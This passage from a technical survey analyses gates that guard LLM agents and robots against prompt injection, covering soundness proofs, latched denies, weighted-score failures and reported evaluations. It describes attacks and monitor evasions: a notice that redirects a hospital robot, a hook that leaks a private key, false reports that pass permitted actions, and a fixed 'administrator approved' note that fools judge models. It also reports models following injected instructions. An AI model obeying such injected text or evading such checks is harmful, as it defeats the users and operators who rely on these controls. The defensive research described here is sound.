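Failing closed can cause harm when inaction is dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) presents a gate for robots that a language model controls. The gate rejects an action if a signature is invalid, a field is missing, the stored state is out of date or the checking code raises an error. A robot arm pressing on a person can't wait for the gate to restart, so Chepuri and Srivastava suggest using a separate policy to authorise a short list of emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or calling for help. They also warn against a controller that runs the model's raw command when the gate is down.

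People can also break absorption. Suppose the kernel denies a $700 transfer to the electrician because the total would reach $1,200, and the screen then shows the user an "approve anyway" button. If pressing the button releases the transfer, the cap holds only until somebody presses it, and an email that fooled the model may also fool the user.

The remedy is to let a human answer an escalation but not reverse a deny. Tripathi and colleagues' authorisation procedure first tests the user's role, the agent's list of tools, the data policy and the budget, and returns deny as soon as one of them fails. The human-approval step comes only after all of them pass. A person who wants to pay the $700 can raise the cap through an authorised settings page. The agent then proposes the transfer again, and the kernel checks it under the new rule. Chepuri and Srivastava use the same approach for a delivery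 robot. If a printed notice says that a nurse station has closed, the robot can't change its destination, but the operator can sign a new mission with a new one.

### Deny once and deny until reset

Absorbing deny applies to a single proposal and doesn't affect the next one. In the earlier example, the gate refused a $200 payment to the plumber because he had already received $900, but a later proposal for $100 could still go through.

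A *latched deny* stays in force for later proposals until an authorised reset. The gate stores one extra bit, L, which some triggering event sets to 1, and it emits an action only if

P(s, a) ∧ K(s, a) ∧ (L = 0)

The email assistant's third rule works like this, because revoking access stops every later email and transfer. AuthGuard-R's register of missions is similar to a latch. Each mission is a signed document with its own identifier, and the register records whether it is active, completed, revoked or expired. Once a mission has ended or the operator has revoked it, the gate rejects every later action under it, even if the signature is valid. The operator has to sign a new mission to start again.

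Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker has no chance of reusing an old mission if the register keeps its contents. If last week's backup is restored after a crash, a mission revoked since then becomes active again without any forgery. The assistant's revocation bit has the same weakness, so it must be kept in storage that survives a restart and cannot be rolled back.

In AuthGuard-R, a person revokes the mission. A designer could instead set the latch automatically after any kernel deny, on the theory that an agent that has tried to break the cap once is under attack. But then one injected email that led to one absurd proposal would stop the assistant for everybody until a person reset the latch.

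### The central result

The main reason to build a two-check gate is a guarantee about the kernel's rules that doesn't depend on the policy check at all.

Let a *trace* be the sequence of actions that the gate has emitted so far, and let R be a rule that each trace either obeys or breaks. The empty trace obeys R. A component is *sound* for R if it never emits a sequence of actions that breaks R. For the kernel, this reduces to a condition on single steps: if the trace so far obeys R and K allows an action in the resulting state, then the trace still obeys R after adding that action.

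**Claim.** If K is sound for R, every trace emitted through G obeys R, whatever P returns.

**Proof.** The proof is by induction on the number of emitted actions. With no actions, the trace is empty and obeys R. Suppose every trace of n actions obeys R, and the gate emits one more action, a. The kernel allowed a, by the definition of G. Since K is sound, the trace of n + 1 actions obeys R. The claim therefore holds for traces of every length.

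For the cap, the relevant state is the recipient's running total, which starts each day at zero. Each transfer that the kernel allows leaves the total at or below $1,000, so no sequence of transfers can push it over. This holds even if the policy check is broken or under an attacker's control, because that check can block a transfer the kernel would allow but can't let through one the kernel refuses.

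Three assumptions do a great deal of work in this short argument:

- *Complete mediation.* The proof adds actions to the trace only through G, so it doesn't cover a payment that bypasses the gate.
- *Correct inputs.* The kernel has to judge the real action in the real state, so the proof relies on the parser and the clock.
- *Unchanged state.* The state that the kernel examined must still hold when the action takes effect.

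Tripathi and colleagues separate the second assumption from the proof with a simple bound. Let c be the true context of an action and ĉ the context that the gate receives. Then

Pr(unsafe action allowed) ≤ Pr(ĉ ≠ c) + Pr(unsafe action allowed | ĉ = c)

A proof about the gate can bring the last term to zero. It can't reduce the chance that a document has the wrong confidentiality label or that a tool's description is out of date. If the context is wrong for 2% of proposals, up to 2% of proposals could still lead to unsafe actions with the proof alone.

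Tripathi and colleagues also prove that their gate admits only actions that meet the encoded policy, and that it admits every such action within a set risk limit. Both results follow directly from their definition of the admissible set, and they note that they are not claiming the policy is complete. In their own evaluation, the runtime intervened on 94.8% of policy-violating events, so about one violation in twenty still got through despite the soundness theorem. They interpret the remaining failures as resulting from errors in the context.

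If the policy check is sound for a rule of its own, the same induction works with P in place of K, and every emitted trace obeys both rules. Soundness is a strong assumption for a learned check, such as the one behind the email rule.

If one check is sound, the whole gate enforces that check's rule. But *transparency*, the property that a gate never blocks or alters a sequence of actions that obeys the rule, requires both checks to avoid false blocks, because either can stop a legitimate payment.

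Combining two checks doesn't help enforce a rule that neither covers. Besanson states this as a proposition, which he admits is close to a tautology, and then demonstrates it with an experiment. He combined three gates, which checked authority, budget and data quality, for a purchasing agent and planted errors in the agent's data. Two kinds of error were wrong but plausible prices. In a baseline run, all 329 of these errors passed all three gates. The detection rate for both kinds was also zero across the full set of 30 runs with different random seeds. More gates of the same sort wouldn't have helped, because the gates had no information that would reveal a plausible wrong price.

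### AuthGuard-R and the robot that goes to the wrong room

Chepuri and Srivastava apply the argument to robots. In their example, a hospital robot is told to carry a package of medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera captures a notice saying that Station 101 is closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103. The language model treats the notice as an instruction and plans a safe route to the wrong place. A safety gate that checks for collisions and excessive speed would allow this plan.

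Chepuri and Srivastava therefore pair the safety gate with an authorisation gate. The operator signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, regions, limits and time window, and the authorisation gate compares each proposed action with it. The robot's controller acts only if both gates accept. This is the same conjunction as with a policy check and a kernel, although the checks are divided slightly differently, because AuthGuard-R's authorisation gate is deterministic and the other gate judges physical safety. The proof is also the same. If the authorisation gate is sound for the mission and the safety gate is sound for its safety model, induction on the number of actions shows that every trace is both authorised and safe.

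The theorem assumes that attackers can't obtain the operator's signing key or tamper with the gates, the clock or the software that estimates the robot's position. The position requirement is a serious one for a mobile robot, because if the software places the robot in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, a correct gate will approve actions in Room 103 that are only right for Room 101. The theorem also takes the signed mission as given, so if the operator signs the wrong destination, the robot will go there.

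Chepuri and Srivastava tested a prototype of about 1,800 lines of Python. They wrote eleven unauthorised actions, designed to be physically safe, and seven legitimate ones. The safety gate alone accepted all eleven unauthorised actions. With both gates, the robot's controller would have received none of those eleven and all seven legitimate ones. This confirms that a safety check doesn't enforce a mission, but it doesn't show that two gates work better than AuthGuard-R alone, because they didn't test AuthGuard-R alone and the attacks included no unsafe actions for the safety gate to block.

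They then ran 240 trials in which a real language model did the planning and read an injected message, such as text from a camera or a printed note. Half the trials used fixed messages. In the other half, a second model read the planner's last response and rewrote the message to be more persuasive. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the injection in 23 of its 120 trials, and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 proposals that deviated from the mission.

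Those figures are good evidence that the planner's own resistance varies too much to rely on, but weaker evidence about the gate. Chepuri and Srivastava counted a proposal as deviating when it broke the signed mission, which is the same test the gate applies, so a correct implementation had to reject every such proposal. The adaptive attacker worked on the planner's answers and didn't search for errors in the gate's parser or stored state. Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary and haven't yet connected the gate to a simulator or a working robot.

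In an early run, the encoded policy left out the mission's condition that the robot could return to base only when its battery was low. The planner proposed going back, and the gate allowed it. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. The paper's theorems held in both cases because they cover only the policy as written.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

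A proof on paper may contain a gap, and the program that runs may differ from the one in the proof. Two projects try to reduce both risks.

Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy language in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The same definitions serve as the running monitor and as the object of the proofs. To combine two policies, an author takes their "meet", which allows an action only if both policies do. There is also a "join", which allows an action if either does. Lean has verified four properties of the language:

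- Adding permissive local rules can't cancel a deny from an existing one.
- If a policy requires another policy, a deny from the required policy stands, whatever the local rules, defaults or exceptions contain.
- The order in which the author lists rules and policies makes no difference.
- A denied action leaves the monitor's stored state exactly as it was.

Tether shows why the definition of G has to include the state. Suppose an agent may upload a status report to an outside website but may not send a confidential inventory there. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into the report file, and runs the upload command again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and denies the second because the copy changed the file's label from "public" to "sensitive". The label also follows the data through any number of intermediate files.

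A shell command's text doesn't reliably reveal what it will do, so Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds its outgoing network requests. It records the system calls, translates them into eleven types of abstract action, such as "copy" and "upload", and submits these to the verified monitor. If the monitor allows every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both. The Lean proofs cover the monitor but not the translation. If the translation missed a copy, a file would have the wrong label, and the monitor would correctly apply its rules to false information. Sistla and colleagues test the translation by generating file operations with known results and carrying them out in many different ways. As a precaution, Tether also assumes that if a script reads one file and then writes another, data passed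 between them.

With a single policy, Tether blocked every in-scope attack on two benchmarks of coding agents, which together had 344 attack runs. It also blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The in-scope attacks exclude those that went through state Tether doesn't trace, such as databases and background services, and those that broke no data-flow rule. Tether can block some of the untraced operations outright, but it can't block an attack whose harm lies entirely in its meaning.

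*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) goes further in ignoring the model. It uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove properties of the software layer between a model and its tools. The Dafny code represents the model as a procedure with no body, known as a "havoc" oracle. The verifier must assume that this procedure could return any action of the declared type, so a successful proof covers every model, honest or hostile, and every sequence of actions it might return.

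Moon and Varshney first write an abstract machine that describes safe behaviour and prove that none of its steps can break the policy, whatever action comes in. They then prove that every step of a more detailed model of the software matches some step of the abstract machine. It follows by induction that the detailed model never breaks the policy either. Putting a policy check in front of such a layer doesn't invalidate this result, because the check only changes which actions arrive and the theorem covers every possible sequence of actions.

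Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The verified version has only four types of action, limits file reads to one folder and tool calls to an approved list, and caps the number of steps. Their guarantee, like Bhattarai and Vu's, would mean little if the list included a general "run this command" action.

The theorem depends on effect exclusivity, which is another name for complete mediation. It also applies to a model of the software, and no proof shows that the running Python matches that model in matters such as timing and concurrency. The most telling limit came from the specifications, which language models wrote and Dafny checked. For one test program, which retrieved documents, the standard template had no field for the program's main effect. A version of the pipeline that could read the program's source left the nearest field empty.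 The safety property then required only that every entry in an empty record be acceptable, which is always true and therefore useless. The proof passed Dafny's check and three further tests meant to catch bad specifications.

### A stricter gate can emit a different action

The gate permits only a subset of what the kernel permits. But with any rule whose decisions depend on earlier events, adding a policy check can lead to actions in the day's log that would not otherwise be there.

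For example, under the $1,000 cap, the agent proposes paying $700 and then $600 to a plumber who has received nothing today. In one run the kernel is the only check, and in the other the policy check also runs, denying the $700 payment and allowing the $600 one.

| Proposal | Kernel alone | Two-check gate |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | emitted, total now $700 | denied by the policy check, total still $0 |
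| $600 | denied, since the total would be $1,300 | emitted, total now $600 |

The two-check gate emitted a $600 transfer that the kernel alone would have blocked. This doesn't violate any law from earlier in the section, because the gate is at least as strict as the kernel when both are in the same state, and after the first proposal the two runs are in different states. Total transfers stay within the cap in both runs.

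Adding the policy check can make the outcome worse. Suppose the $700 was a genuine invoice that the policy check wrongly denied, and the $600 was a fraudulent one that it missed. The kernel alone would have paid the genuine invoice and, by luck, refused the fraudulent one. With the policy check added, the gate refuses the genuine invoice and pays the fraudulent one. An operator can promise that the gate will never exceed the cap, but not that the kernel would have allowed every one of the gate's actions in a run without the policy check.

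The example also shows that the kernel's counter must record emitted actions, not proposals. If it added the $700 when the agent proposed it, the later $600 would bring the total to $1,300, and the kernel would refuse the payment even though no money had moved. An attacker could use up a recipient's allowance with proposals that could never pass. Counting proposals would restore the simple relation between the two runs, because the kernel's state would no longer depend on the policy check, but the kernel would then enforce a limit on requests instead of the rule's limit on money sent.

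Tether is verified to leave the state unchanged when it denies an action, which rules out this error. If a gate runs its kernel first, the kernel may add $700 to the total before the policy check denies the transfer, and the gate must then subtract the $700. Running the kernel last avoids the need for this correction.

Sub-agents complicate the counting. Suppose an agent with $1,000 left hands work to three sub-agents, and each receives a limit equal to what the parent has left. No single limit exceeds $1,000, but together the three could spend $3,000. Tripathi and colleagues require the amounts to add up:

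amount kept by the parent + sum of amounts reserved for sub-agents ≤ amount remaining

The parent could keep $400 and reserve $200 for each sub-agent. Each reservation has to be one indivisible step, like the kernel's update of the running total. A reservation counts money before anyone has spent it, so the gate should return whatever is left when a sub-agent finishes. Otherwise unspent reservations would block later payments, as counted proposals would.

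### Why a weighted score is weaker

Some systems add the checks' scores instead of requiring every check to allow the action. Each check gives a score between 0 and 1, the system multiplies it by a weight, and the action passes if the sum reaches a threshold. This can prevent one overcautious check from blocking everything, but it also means a high score from one check can offset a zero from another.

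Besanson worked out when this happens. Let the weights be w₁, …, wₙ, none of them negative, let the threshold be τ, and let a score of 0 count as a veto. For each check, add up the weights of all the others. The largest of these sums, L*, is the total weight minus the smallest single weight. Some vetoed action can pass exactly when

τ ≤ L*

To see why, suppose the check with the smallest weight scores an action 0 and every other check scores it 1. The weighted sum is L*, so the action passes if the threshold is L* or lower. An action that any check has vetoed can score at most the combined weight of the remaining checks, which is never more than L*. A threshold above L* therefore blocks every vetoed action.

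When the policy check and the kernel each have a weight of 0.5, L* is 0.5. An action that scores 1 from the policy check and 0 from the kernel has a combined score of 0.5. It passes at a threshold of 0.5, so a persuasive email could get a $5,000 transfer past the cap, but it fails at a threshold of 0.6. At that higher threshold, the system behaves exactly like a conjunctive gate as long as both checks return only 0 or 1.

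The operator can lose that safety by adding a third check. Suppose all three checks have a weight of one third and the threshold stays at 0.6. L* rises to two thirds, which is above the threshold, so the kernel's veto fails again whenever the other two checks approve. The gate now allows actions it used to block, which can't happen when a check is added to a conjunctive gate in a fixed state. Even with two checks, fractional scores can let a suspicious action through. If the kernel gives 1 and the policy check gives 0.2, which presumably signals strong suspicion, the weighted sum is 0.6 and the action passes.

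Besanson first made the broader claim that essentially any such scoring system would override vetoes. An independent reviewer refuted it with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2.5. A vetoed action can then score at most 2, so every veto holds. The corrected lemma has a short proof, though Besanson still marks its general form as awaiting human review. A program has confirmed the lemma for three gates in 1,064 cases.

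Besanson also measured how much a weighted score could let through if its weights were poorly chosen. Three gates with five possible verdicts each give 125 combinations of verdicts, and in 98 of them at least one gate blocks or escalates. Taking the strictest verdict holds back all 98. He tried 264 combinations of weights and thresholds, and the worst let 48 of the 98 through.

One setting that produces the 48 gives a single gate all the weight, with a threshold of 0.5. That gate lets the action run on three of its five verdicts, and the other two gates can return any of 25 pairs of verdicts, so 75 combinations pass. In 27 of these, all three gates allow the action. In the other 48, at least one gate with no weight returns a verdict that would block it. Few designers would choose such an extreme setting on purpose, and the share of possible combinations isn't an estimate of how often real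 vetoes would fail. Besanson considers weighted scores appropriate for choosing among actions that have already passed every hard requirement, such as picking the cheapest of several permitted suppliers.

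## Which rules can a kernel enforce, and which need judgement?

The soundness proof for the two-check gate holds for any rule that the kernel enforces on its own. A kernel that denies everything never breaks a rule, so the harder task is enforcing a rule without blocking acceptable work. Whether a kernel can do that depends on when a violation becomes visible and which facts the kernel can establish itself.

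### Violations that show in time

Once the assistant has sent a plumber $1,100 in a day, it has broken the $1,000 cap, and nothing it does later can change that. The actions up to and including the last transfer form a *bad prefix*, an opening part of a trace for which every continuation breaks the rule. A rule is a *safety property* if every trace that breaks it has a finite bad prefix.

The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because no finite record can prove a violation. If the assistant pays the plumber and then does nothing for a year, it could still confirm the payment tomorrow.

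Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties. These monitors follow a program's actions one at a time and halt it when the next action would break the policy. Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result as two conditions: the sequence of actions must be enough to determine whether a run complies, and a compliant run must also comply at every earlier point. The first condition excludes rules that compare different runs, such as "the assistant's replies to strangers would be the same whatever the user's private mail contained".

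Basin and his co-authors then separated the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Suppose a rule requires a confirmation within an hour of each payment. This is a safety property because a violation can be detected once the hour has passed, but the kernel can't stop time from passing or make the agent write the confirmation.

Monitors can enforce more rules if they can hold actions back. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can halt a program, suppress a single action or insert one. An edit automaton can enforce the original confirmation rule by holding each payment in a buffer until the program proposes the confirmation, then releasing both, so a payment without a confirmation never goes through.

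### What a gate can enforce when actions are final

Ray asks what a gate can enforce if it must decide before each irreversible action and can't hold the action for later. His gate receives the actions emitted so far, the new proposal and a fixed set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a message contains personal data. It can allow the proposal, block it or substitute another action. The gate is sound if the emitted actions never contain a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if the emitted sequence matches the proposed one at every step whenever the proposed sequence obeys the rule.

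His Theorem 1 covers any rule that at least one trace obeys. For such a rule, a deterministic gate can be both sound and transparent if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's program can recognise every *good prefix*, a finite trace that the agent can continue without breaking the rule. The programs he considers have a finite set of internal states, a few storage slots and counters, including a separate counter for each recipient. If the gate may be any computer program, the second condition is that some program can always decide, given the yes-or-no facts, whether a prefix is good.

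One direction of the proof is a method for building the gate. The gate uses the recogniser to check whether the trace would still be good after the proposed action, and blocks the action if not. It is sound because it allows only good prefixes, and transparent because every prefix of a trace that obeys a safety property is good.

For the other direction, suppose a sound and transparent gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace breaks the rule even though each of its finite prefixes can be extended to a trace that obeys it. If an agent proposes the actions of this trace one by one, transparency requires the gate to allow each one, because the history including that action is still a prefix of a trace that obeys the rule. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden trace, which contradicts soundness.

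The confirmation rule is Ray's example. When the agent proposes its first payment, the gate can allow it, but then the agent may never confirm, and the gate can't recall the money. The gate can instead block the payment, but that may stop an agent that would have paid and then confirmed, as the rule requires. An edit automaton avoids this problem only because it can delay the payment, which would fail if the agent were waiting for the bank's receipt before writing the confirmation.

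Letting the gate substitute one action for another or choose at random doesn't let it enforce any more rules. This result covers escalation to a human only if the human always returns a safe choice, and Ray makes no claim about people who can be wrong.

### The three rules of the email assistant

The theorem gives the same verdict on the form of all three rules:

| Rule | What completes a violation | What the gate must store | Facts the gate needs |
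|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No personal data to unapproved recipients | One email | The approved list | The recipient, and whether the message contains personal data |
| 2. At most $1,000 per recipient per day | The transfer that takes the total past $1,000 | One total per recipient and day | The recipient, amount and date |
| 3. Nothing sent after revocation | One email or transfer | One bit | Whether the user has revoked access |

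Rule 1 is also a safety property, because a single email is enough to break it. A gate could enforce it exactly if it could always tell whether an email contains personal data. The theorem assumes that this judgement is correct, so with a fallible judge it applies to rule 1 only as far as the judge is right.

An operator might want a tool that checks rules before they are used and warns when one can never block anything, perhaps because of a typing error. Ray proves that no such tool can work for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that go up, go down and test for zero. Such counters can simulate any computation, so the tool would have to solve the halting problem, which means deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. A gate could still enforce each of these rules one step at a time.

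Caps and revocation belong to a simpler family of rules that a tool can analyse. Their counters only go up, so the tool can treat all totals above $1,000 as one case. Recipients don't affect each other's totals, so the tool needs to examine only one recipient. If a designer lets refunds lower the running total, the rule no longer belongs to this family, and Ray's guarantee that the analysis will finish no longer applies.

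### The price of a fallible judge

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge for rule 1 gives only three scores:

| Score | Share of emails that break rule 1 | Share of harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% |
| Middle | 20% | 25% |
| Low | 10% | 70% |

If the gate blocks only emails with high scores, it misses 30% of violations and blocks 5% of harmless emails. If it also blocks emails with middle scores, it misses 10% of violations and blocks 30% of harmless emails. Blocking a random fraction of the middle-scoring emails, such as half, gives rates in between. The gate can catch every violation only by blocking every email.

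Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to this trade-off. For each tolerated miss rate, the lemma gives the decision rule with the fewest false blocks. That rule blocks first where violations are most common relative to harmless cases, which in the table means high scores, then middle, then low. No rule based on the same information can do better, including a wrapper that queries the judge twice, averages its answers or passes them through another program.

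The limit depends on the information used. A score contains less information than the message it summarises, so a better model reading the same email may improve on the results in the table. Adding information, such as the earlier messages in the thread, can't worsen the best achievable trade-off, but it can confuse a particular model. A second judge helps only if it uses information the first one lost or never had, and it helps less when both tend to miss the same messages.

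### What calibration guarantees

An operator can choose the threshold from examples using conformal calibration. Suppose 19 emails are known to break rule 1. The judge scores them, and the operator sets the threshold at the second-lowest score. If the next violation resembles these 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses it only if its score is in one of the two lowest places, so the chance of a miss is 2 in 20, or 10%.

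This holds for any judge, however its scores are distributed. But the 10% is an average over possible sets of examples and future violations, so it doesn't apply to each kind of email separately. A poor judge can also meet the target by blocking nearly everything.

A lower target for missed violations requires more known violations. With fewer than 19, the method can meet a 5% target only by blocking every email. If an episode has 20 proposals and the operator wants at most 5% of episodes to contain a miss, Ray's simplest certificate divides the 5% by 20. Each proposal then has a target of 0.25%, which requires at least 399 known violations. Calibrating on whole episodes avoids the division but requires example episodes that resemble those in real use.

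An attacker can break the assumption behind the guarantee. In Ray's model, the attacker may change a limited part of the text that the judge reads, while the action and its effect stay the same. Let δ be the target for the episode, H the number of proposals and η the most that such changes can raise the miss rate at any threshold. Then

Pr(unsafe episode) ≤ min(1, δ + Hη)

With a 5% target, 20 proposals and an η of one percentage point, the bound rises to 25%. The operator can compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, but only with a proven upper limit on η that is smaller than the target for each proposal. Testing a few attacks gives only a lower limit on η.

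Blocking can also change what the agent does next. Ray constructs two systems, A and B, that behave identically without a gate and have equally uninformative judges. In both, the first proposal is harmful with some probability, taken here as one half, and if the gate allows it, the second is harmless. After a block, system A proposes something harmless, while system B proposes something harmful half the time. A gate that must never allow harm has to block the first proposal in both systems and the second proposal in system B. On average, it blocks 0.5 harmless proposals per episode in system A and 1.0 in system B. The operator can't tell which system they have from logs recorded before the gate was installed.

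### The judges in practice

Ray had 23 judges score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 came from ordinary user tasks and 35 from attackers' goals. He measured AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random violation above a random harmless case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models weren't reliably better.

At a 5% miss target, calibration made every judge block everything because the half of the data used for calibration contained too few violations. At a 10% target, the Gemma-2-9B judge missed 1.0% of violations but falsely blocked 78% of harmless instructions. The test gave judges the instructions without the surrounding context, so a deployed judge might do better. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, also at the 10% target, a judge with seven billion parameters falsely blocked 3% of harmless calls,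 while one with three billion blocked 58%.

Whether a call is authorised can depend on where the instruction came from. In 123 pairs of cases, the proposed call and all the text were the same, and only the source of the instruction differed: the user in one case and a tool's output in the other. The judge with seven billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 116 pairs. The judge with three billion did so in 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108.

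Most of the judges were easy to manipulate. Ray added a fixed 16-token note claiming that an administrator had approved the action. With the threshold held at 0.5, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges he tested this way. The data didn't establish a rise for the other three. He chose the note in advance, so an attacker who tailored the text to each judge could raise the miss rate further.

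He then put two gates in front of the agent whose 949 ungated episodes had included 45 successful attacks:

| | No gate | Judge with 3 billion parameters | Judge with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in 949 episodes | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Share of calls blocked | none | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge was safe because it blocked most of what the agent proposed. The improvement with the larger judge was too small to rule out chance.

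In a further comparison of 389 matched episodes, the smaller judge's gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with the gate. For the larger judge, the counts were 29 and 22. These new successes show that blocking an action can change what the agent does next, so an operator has to test a judge with the gate running as well as on stored examples.

### False content in a permitted action

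Even a strict deterministic monitor allows some attacks that only judgement could catch. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares defences on 13 tasks with simulated tools. Its strongest monitor, called task-bound, permits only the actions that the user's request needs and stops confidential data from leaving.

Two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, each went through 156 attack episodes behind this monitor. The smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of episodes and the larger in 84%. The monitor let through 2 of the 156 attacks for the smaller model and 12 for the larger.

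All 14 came from the same task, in which the agent had to report a pressure reading and the injected text made it write a false report. The user had asked for a report in that place, so the tool, the file and the permissions were correct, and only the content was wrong. A check on the action's arguments can't detect this unless it has another source for the true reading. Aljumaily and colleagues point out that the same attacks can pass whichever model is used, but the number that do pass depends on how readily the model obeys the injected text.

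The counts are low partly because the monitor's list of permitted actions is the same list used for scoring. The attackers also didn't adapt, and a false report counted only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, so paraphrased ones were missed. Simpler monitors did much worse in a test on 33 attack variants that changed how an action was written. A list of permitted tools would have admitted 27 of them, a first attempt at argument checks 18, a hardened version of those checks 6, and the task-bound monitor 1.

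When Aljumaily and colleagues marked untrusted text as data and added a learned detector in front of the task-bound monitor, no attack succeeded in 156 episodes with either model. The larger model still completed all its harmless tasks, but the smaller one completed 44%, compared with 71% behind the monitor alone. In their simulation of a fully compromised agent, 23.1% of episodes ended in an unauthorised effect with or without the learned layers, always through permitted actions such as a false report or an email with a phishing link.

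A human could read the report, but human reviewers also make mistakes. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who starts out catching 90% of violations and tires with repeated requests. Without a monitor, a compromised agent that kept asking eventually got a severe action approved in every episode. Automatically denying all requests after the first in each episode cut this to 17.3% of episodes. With the task-bound monitor in place, adding review of actions taken after the agent had read untrusted text lowered average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a scale of 10. No real people took part, so these figures depend on assumptions about the reviewer.

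### The facts behind a shell command

In *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, Jing (2026) measured how well a deterministic gate can recover the facts it needs from computer commands, which are harder to interpret than payments. A separate component turns each command into a structured action with a verb, the objects it affects and whether each object is in a protected zone. The gate then returns allow, ask or deny.

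The gate gave the expected verdict on all 61 cases of a fixed test table, in two rounds. Since a designer can tune rules to fit a table, Jing also planted 50 faults in the gate, one at a time, to check whether the tests would detect them. They detected 46. Three of the other four revealed situations that no test case covered, and whether the tests detected the last one depended on which files were on the test machine.

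Jing next ran 65 scripts with and without the gate. Without it, 25 scripts had a forbidden effect. The gate prevented all of these effects and still let all eight harmless scripts run. The same policy written for AppArmor, an access-control system built into Linux, failed to prevent 8 of the 25 effects. But when the gate also stopped every action marked "ask", it blocked all eight harmless scripts, because it had marked comments and other template text around the real commands as "ask". After Jing removed this text, the stricter setting blocked none of the harmless scripts.

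These results come from a fixed set of cases, with no attacker searching for a way around the gate. The gate's design also means it can't carry information from one statement in a sequence to the next, identify an object from a symbolic name without a path, or detect effects outside the file system. It can't enforce any rule that depends on such information, even if the rule is a safety property.

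The facts a rule depends on can also change when a gate moves to another system. Jing adapted rules from Windows to Linux and found that one rule protected something different on Linux, even though its wording was the same. Windows ignores capitalization in the names of environment variables (named settings that programs share), while Linux treats names that differ only in capitalization as separate variables.

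### Deciding later

Ray's impossibility result assumes that the gate must decide when the agent proposes an action. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that assumption. Its monitor can release an effect, refuse it or defer it. A deferred effect stays invisible to the outside world while the agent continues working, and the monitor must decide before the effect becomes irreversible.

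In one example, an outside guide tells a coding agent to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many honest guides recommend hooks, so the monitor has no good grounds for blocking this one, but it can't confirm that this one is safe either. It stores the hook in a temporary layer that only the agent can use. When the agent later saves a new version of the code, the hook runs and tries to send out the user's private key. The monitor blocks the transmission, and the component that rules on deferred effects can now use the attempt as evidence for discarding the hook.

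Kairos runs the agent in a virtual machine and controls its file and network connections from outside. It can hold file changes in the temporary layer. If a request's reply would only report success, Kairos can hold the request and give the agent a stand-in reply. When the agent needs the real reply, such as the contents of a web page, Kairos has to allow or block the request at once.

A written policy allows an effect if the values that determine it, such as a recipient, come from trusted sources and the data may go to that destination. Effects that the policy neither allows nor forbids go to an "oracle", which in the tests was a language model. With GPT-4.1 as the agent on AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, about the same as the 82.7% it completed without a defence. When Hempel and colleagues refused all the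 effects that would have gone to the oracle, attack success hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks.

When an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user told the agent to follow a document, because the oracle treated this as permission for whatever the document said. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, so one who knew the oracle's instructions could probably do better.

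The extra language-model calls raised token use by 17.7% on harmless runs and 33.6% under attack. The controls added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request. Lost work was a larger drawback on a benchmark of open-ended tasks, where the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%, because later steps often depended on the result of a held effect.

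The benchmarks used simulated tools, so these success rates measure the decision procedure without the virtual machine around it. The policy recognises a value by matching it against text from trusted sources, and the threat model excludes agents that deliberately disguise values.

Kairos lets either the policy or the oracle release an effect that no rule forbids, so it isn't a conjunctive gate. The benchmark policies contained no forbidding rules. To require both checks, an operator would have to write the cap and the revocation rule as refusals that the oracle can't override. The kernel would also have to test the cap again when it releases a held payment.

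### Dividing the rules

These results support giving the kernel every rule whose violation it can detect before the harmful action runs, using facts from a source the agent can't influence. The cap and the revocation rule qualify. An "eventually" rule can often be rewritten to qualify. For example, "No new payment while an earlier one lacks a confirmation" is a safety property that the kernel can enforce by storing one bit. It doesn't guarantee that the last payment will be confirmed, but at most one confirmation can be missing. Alternatively, the kernel can hold back an effect that can wait.

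The policy check should handle rules that depend on meaning, and the operator should narrow the question it has to answer. Rule 1 allows personal data to go to approved recipients, so a simple lookup can clear emails to them, and only the rest need a judge. If 90% of harmless emails go to approved recipients, a judge that wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless emails it examines will block about 1% of all harmless emails.

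The same approach can reduce the kinds of attack that got past the task-bound monitor. A program can't tell in general whether a written report is honest, but it can check a reported pressure against the gauge if it has its own connection to it. The kernel can then check the number, but the policy check or a human still has to judge the text around it.

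## How much protection does the second check add, and what does it cost?

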